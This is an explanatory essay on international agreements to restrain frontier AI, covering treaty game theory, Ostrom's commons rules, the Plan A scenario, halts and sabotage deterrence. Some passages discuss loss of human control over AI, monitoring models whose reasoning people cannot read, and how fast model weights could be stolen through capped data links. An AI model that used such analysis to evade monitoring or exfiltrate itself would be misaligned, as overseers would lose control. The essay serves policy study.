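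Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that holds back loses 25 but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 10. If all ten hold back, each has a net gain of 75 (100 − 25). But a country that leaves while the other nine continue gains 90. The nine could threaten to stop holding back too, but each would lose its own net gain of 65, so the deserter has little reason to believe them. Only a treaty of three countries is stable. Its members gain 5 each. If one leaves, the other two would each lose 25 to gain 20, so they stop too and the deserter gets nothing. No fourth country joins, because it gains 30 outside and would gain only 15 inside.

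Barrett found that treaties like this attract many members mainly when there is little to gain. If a country gave up 85 by showing restraint in the example, nine countries would sign, but each would gain only 5.

Two countries are better placed to keep an agreement than ten. If each loses 15 through its own restraint, both still gain 5 overall by holding back together, and if either stops, the other will too. An agreement that depended only on the United States and China could therefore enforce itself, provided that each noticed a breach before the other had built an unbeatable lead.

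The Montreal Protocol held a much larger group together by making it costly to stay out: its members stopped trading in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined. Suppose, in the ten-country example, that restraint again costs 25 but each outsider now loses 4 for every member of the treaty. The last outsider gets 90 − 36, or 54, and would get 75 by joining. Once four countries are members, a fifth does better to join, and so do the rest. To avoid starting with too few members, negotiators agreed that the protocol would take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. From 1990, richer members also helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

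Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders. Few companies can design or make them, so most countries would take the threat seriously. China would have less to fear, since it is already trying to do without American chips.

Villages have also managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for centuries without a state to enforce the rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for what the lasting arrangements had in common. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred people from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money.

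Ostrom drew eight conditions from such cases. Everyone knows who may use the resource. The rules suit local circumstances, and users help make them. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and people can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. The government lets users organise themselves, and large systems divide the work among several levels.

Frontier developers are few and easy to identify, which helps meet the first condition, but American competition law may deny them the freedom to organise. Ostrom's villagers also had a margin for error that AI developers may lack. A pasture usually recovers from one summer of overgrazing, so a village could safely punish a first offender lightly.

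### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people cooperate to avoid a shared disaster in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each player had €20 in savings, ten cheap tokens worth €0.10 each and ten expensive ones worth €1 each. Every token a player gave to the group paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group gave fewer tokens than a set threshold, each player lost €15. Players could announce targets and make pledges beforehand, but did not have to keep them.

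Half of the groups knew that the threshold was 150 tokens, while the others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. For half of the groups in each set, Barrett and Dannenberg also made the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20.

With a known threshold and a known loss, everyone can safely give 15 tokens, because a player who withholds one €1 token triggers a €15 loss. Each player ends with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody gives anything. When the threshold is uncertain, each token above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the giver, and the group payment adds €0.05, so the giver gets back €0.20 for a €1 token. The ten players together gain €2 from the token, but each does better by leaving the giving to others, so the uncertainty turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

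The students behaved much as this predicts. Most groups reached a known threshold, even when they did not know how large the loss would be. When they did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed and disaster became almost certain. By the arithmetic above, giving enough to be safe is an equilibrium only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 tokens. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and hardly ever did when it was wide.

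Nobody knows at what level of AI capability people would lose control. Two governments that both fear a catastrophe might each go a little further, as the students did. Research on where the danger begins may therefore help an agreement more than research on how bad the disaster would be. But the students gave their tokens once and could not punish anyone. Governments that can inspect each other can agree on a line well short of the likely danger and respond to anyone who crosses it.

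### The parts of Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, the agreement it recommends, as a year-by-year scenario. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that US leaders in the scenario make only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

The two countries would first declare their computing capacity. They would trace existing chips through sales records, post auditors in the factories that make new ones, and move the chips to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

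Both countries then stop large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029. According to a supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, inspectors could visit data centres to check that the research had stopped, without seeing any company's methods.

When training resumes, it takes place only in special research data centres, which publish nearly all their code, algorithms and experiments but keep model weights and some training data secret. Separate data centres run approved models for customers, and most customers' work stays private. Auditors from both countries watch the research centres, which may send out only about one megabyte of data a second. At that rate, stealing a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 23 days. Alexander says it would take decades to steal a model, which would be true only if models were much larger or the thief could use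 only a small fraction of the connection.

The two governments jointly raise a ceiling on AI capability. They pause in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work on safety, before going on to superintelligence around 2040. They also limit the production of robots and computing power to fourfold growth a year. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* expects this limit to be the hardest part to negotiate, because the two sides have no obvious figure to agree on.

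Finally, each country builds its new data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If the agreement ends, both countries lose the computing power they have added under it.

| Part of Plan A | Obstacle it addresses |
|---|---|
| Declared chips and inspection | Each government's fear that the other is racing in secret |
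| Six-month stop | AI advancing faster than diplomats can negotiate |
| Published research | Companies' hope of gaining a lead through secret methods |
| Common, rising ceiling | China's unwillingness to stay behind, and companies' need for new products |
| Destruction of new data centres | The growing gain from breaking the agreement |

Publishing research is the boldest answer to competition between companies. The supplement gives the example of models that reason in a form people cannot read. Many researchers would rather avoid such models, because an AI is easier to monitor if it reasons in words. But each company has a reason to develop them in case its rivals do. If every method becomes public immediately, a company that takes the risk of developing such models gives its rivals the same advantage.

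Companies would still have an incentive to hurry, since they could profit from being a few months ahead in turning a public method into a product. AI also advanced quickly in the years when companies published most of their methods, including the transformer design that Google researchers described in 2017. Openness would also help any secret project. The authors very roughly estimate that 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak under full publication, 47 percent if auditors published edited reports, and 14 percent if researchers and auditors could not leave the data centre. They still prefer publication because they worry more about governments writing bad rules than about secret projects.

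Plan A does less about inertia in government. Alexander thinks some of the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare, and a six-month stop is short compared with most negotiations in this field. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The Plan A team would partly agree. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen.

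The plan also lacks the small penalties and easy ways to settle disputes that Ostrom found in lasting arrangements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks what the governments would do about a suspected breach before they destroyed each other's most valuable investments, and whether they would need "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Negotiators could fill part of this gap by agreeing on escalating responses. An unexplained reading at one site could lead to an extra inspection, then suspension of the site, then a delay in raising the offender's ceiling.

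### What inspectors could find out

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could begin doing this immediately. Fewer visits would be needed if chips reported their own location.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what can be verified now or in the near future. The list includes the amount and location of computing power, and how much of it goes into training models and how much into running finished ones. Training and running are getting harder to tell apart, because reinforcement learning trains a model partly by running it many times. The list also includes the origin of training data and compliance with safety tests, though proof that a company ran a test does not show that its model is safe.

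Inspectors would have the most trouble with undeclared chips. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its ten million chips would have 150,000 for a secret project. Alexander reports an estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project assumes that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that rule, a project with 1.5 percent of the computing power would take about 19 years to do what a project with all of it could do in one. Leaked algorithms would shorten that time, as would any improvement that let researchers train dangerous models on a few chips.

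Agreements on AI in weapons would also be hard to verify, because a drone's software can be changed in minutes and no army wants a rival's inspectors to examine its drones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds workable ways to verify several kinds of agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as drones. An agreement about large data centres therefore has much better prospects than one about AI in general. The paper recommends investing in verification now, which would make later agreements cheaper and less of a threat to national secrets.

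### Would a complete halt last?

The AI Futures Project calls the main alternative Plan S, for "shut it all down". Under it, governments would ban AI research that needs large amounts of computing power. Inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody was doing such research, which is easier than judging whether a permitted experiment is dangerous.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, favour a halt to frontier AI development. They want governments first to build an "off switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop frontier AI everywhere. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue without catastrophe, which might take decades.

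Alexander argues that no agreement is likely to last that long. The series of treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which began with START in 1991, ended when New START expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. If a halt collapsed after some decades, the race would start again, perhaps between governments on worse terms than today. Secret projects would also have had that time to catch up, and cheaper chips might have put dangerous AI within reach of many more people.

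The authors' own forecast for Plan A supports his point. According to Friedman, they see about a 48 percent chance that it would collapse or be in serious trouble within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, and the agreement would have a 27 percent chance of surviving 20 years and a 4 percent chance of surviving 50.

But the risk need not be the same every year. Inspectors and officials settle into routines that are hard to abandon, and some arms agreements have lasted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although North Korea left it. Supporters of a halt could also plan to resume development after several years of safety research, much as Plan A does. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to build more capable systems in the meantime.

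Some supporters of a halt want governments to make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous by destroying many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that print their circuits. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines of this kind, so rebuilding would be slow and hard to hide. If the agreement failed, the race would restart with far fewer chips and much less capacity to make them.

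This would be very expensive, because the same factories make chips for phones and ordinary computers. It would also make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips has a thousandth of the world's supply if there are 100 million chips in total, but a tenth if only a million are left.

### When the remedy adds to the danger

Plan A takes the opposite course and lets countries build far more computing power while holding back new algorithms. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this would make any breakdown of the agreement worse. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's rule for computing power, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the agreement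 could also use every published algorithm that the two governments had banned.

The threat to destroy data centres is meant to prevent either side from breaching the agreement, but Davidson doubts it would work, for three reasons. The other side might need days to detect a breach, by which time the offender could have won or copied its models elsewhere. It might then need days more to destroy the data centres, especially if the offender had secretly disabled the off switches or sent troops to defend them. And it might decide not to destroy them at all.

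The last problem worries him most. Countries hold back from launching nuclear weapons because they expect the other side to launch too. In Plan A, a country that destroys its rival's data centres expects to lose its own, which gives it a reason not to carry out the threat. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the data centres and factories on both sides, doing enormous harm to its own people, or leave them intact and join the race. In Barrett's terms, the penalty is large but not very credible, because China would probably choose destruction only if its leaders were still convinced that a fast race would be disastrous for everyone.

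Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies. Removing human approval would also contradict the understanding Bessent reported in November 2026 that humans should take part in major military decisions.

Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and data centres and improve capability slowly through software. Governments could build data centres later if software proved too dangerous, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones they already had. However, better software is easier to steal than chips, and the most efficient systems may reason in ways people cannot read. Davidson is unsure which course is safer, but he would begin with software because that choice is easier to reverse.

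He also worries that Plan A would strengthen China. In the scenario, the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China before the agreement, but less than twice as much by 2040. If the agreement then failed and nobody destroyed anything, China would enter the race in a much stronger position. China would sign partly because the agreement narrows this gap, so an American government could remove the risk only by making the agreement less attractive to China.

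### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that each state threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to overwhelming power. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state could start by spying on a project and secretly interfering with its training, then attack a data centre's networks or power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. If every state expected this response, none would gain by racing.

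Threatening sabotage does not require slow treaty negotiations, and it can be more credible than the threat in Plan A because a state that cripples a rival's project does not automatically lose its own data centres. But the rival may retaliate, and an attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could start a war. States would also have to guess which projects would provoke an attack. Plan A is partly an attempt to remove these dangers by having both sides agree on limits in advance and put their data centres within reach.

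*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that deterrence by sabotage requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but open enough for rival states to see their progress and interfere. This balance may hold while training needs many thousands of chips in a few large buildings, but it would fail if a state could train dangerous models in small, hidden sites. Even while the balance holds, the threat of sabotage only keeps AI from exceeding the level that rivals would tolerate, and doesn't give anyone a safe way to go further.

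### Restrictions that outlive their purpose

An agreement could also last too long. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because people objected to sonic booms. The rule limited speed instead of noise, so it also prohibited quieter designs. It was still in force in 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it. A limit on computing power could also stay in place after researchers had learned to train large models safely.

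In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson made a broader criticism of the "long reflection". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and other philosophers had suggested that once humanity was safe from extinction, it might spend a long time considering its values before taking any irreversible step. Hanson replied that small everyday choices constantly cause irreversible change, and that preventing it for centuries would require something close to a world government. He argued that people would get used to a static world and come to think it right, and that if ending the period required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

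Hanson accepted that the world might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and an AI agreement might do no more than that. Plan A allows very rapid economic growth and has a rough end date. But Hanson's point about consensus still applies, because the United States and China would both have to agree that it was safe to raise the limit. Either could refuse because it feared the next step or because it was doing well under the existing limit.

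Negotiators can make an agreement expire unless both sides renew it, but then either can end it by doing nothing. As a compromise, the Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement could have a shorter first term and fixed dates for reviewing each limit.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what people alive today would lose by waiting for superintelligence. All of them will die without great advances in medicine, so he argued that building it is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than Russian roulette. If people have 40 more years to live on average, and superintelligence would give them 1,400, building it at once raises their life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds about 97 percent.

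They may still do better to wait, because the risk may fall in the meantime. Suppose the risk is now 20 percent, safety research removes a quarter of what remains each year, and about 0.8 percent of people die each year from other causes. A person's chance of living to benefit is then 80 percent with no delay and peaks at 92 percent with a seven-year delay. With a 28-year delay, it is back below 80 percent. If research removed only a fiftieth of the remaining risk each year, even a one-year delay would lower the chance.

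In many of Bostrom's calculations, the best course is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Plan A also puts its longest pause late, when AI systems can help with safety research, but it starts restricting development earlier than he might like.

Bostrom's result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he had calculated that if they count equally, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. People alive today might also refuse the gamble, since many would not risk their children's lives for a chance at a much longer life of their own.

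People would lose less by waiting for superintelligence if weaker AI could provide much of the medicine in the meantime. Alexander expects the expert-level systems of Plan A to cure cancer by about 2035. If he is right, people would have much less reason to end the agreement early. Governments would face growing pressure from ageing and sick voters to lift the limit on AI capabilities if systems within it produced few cures.
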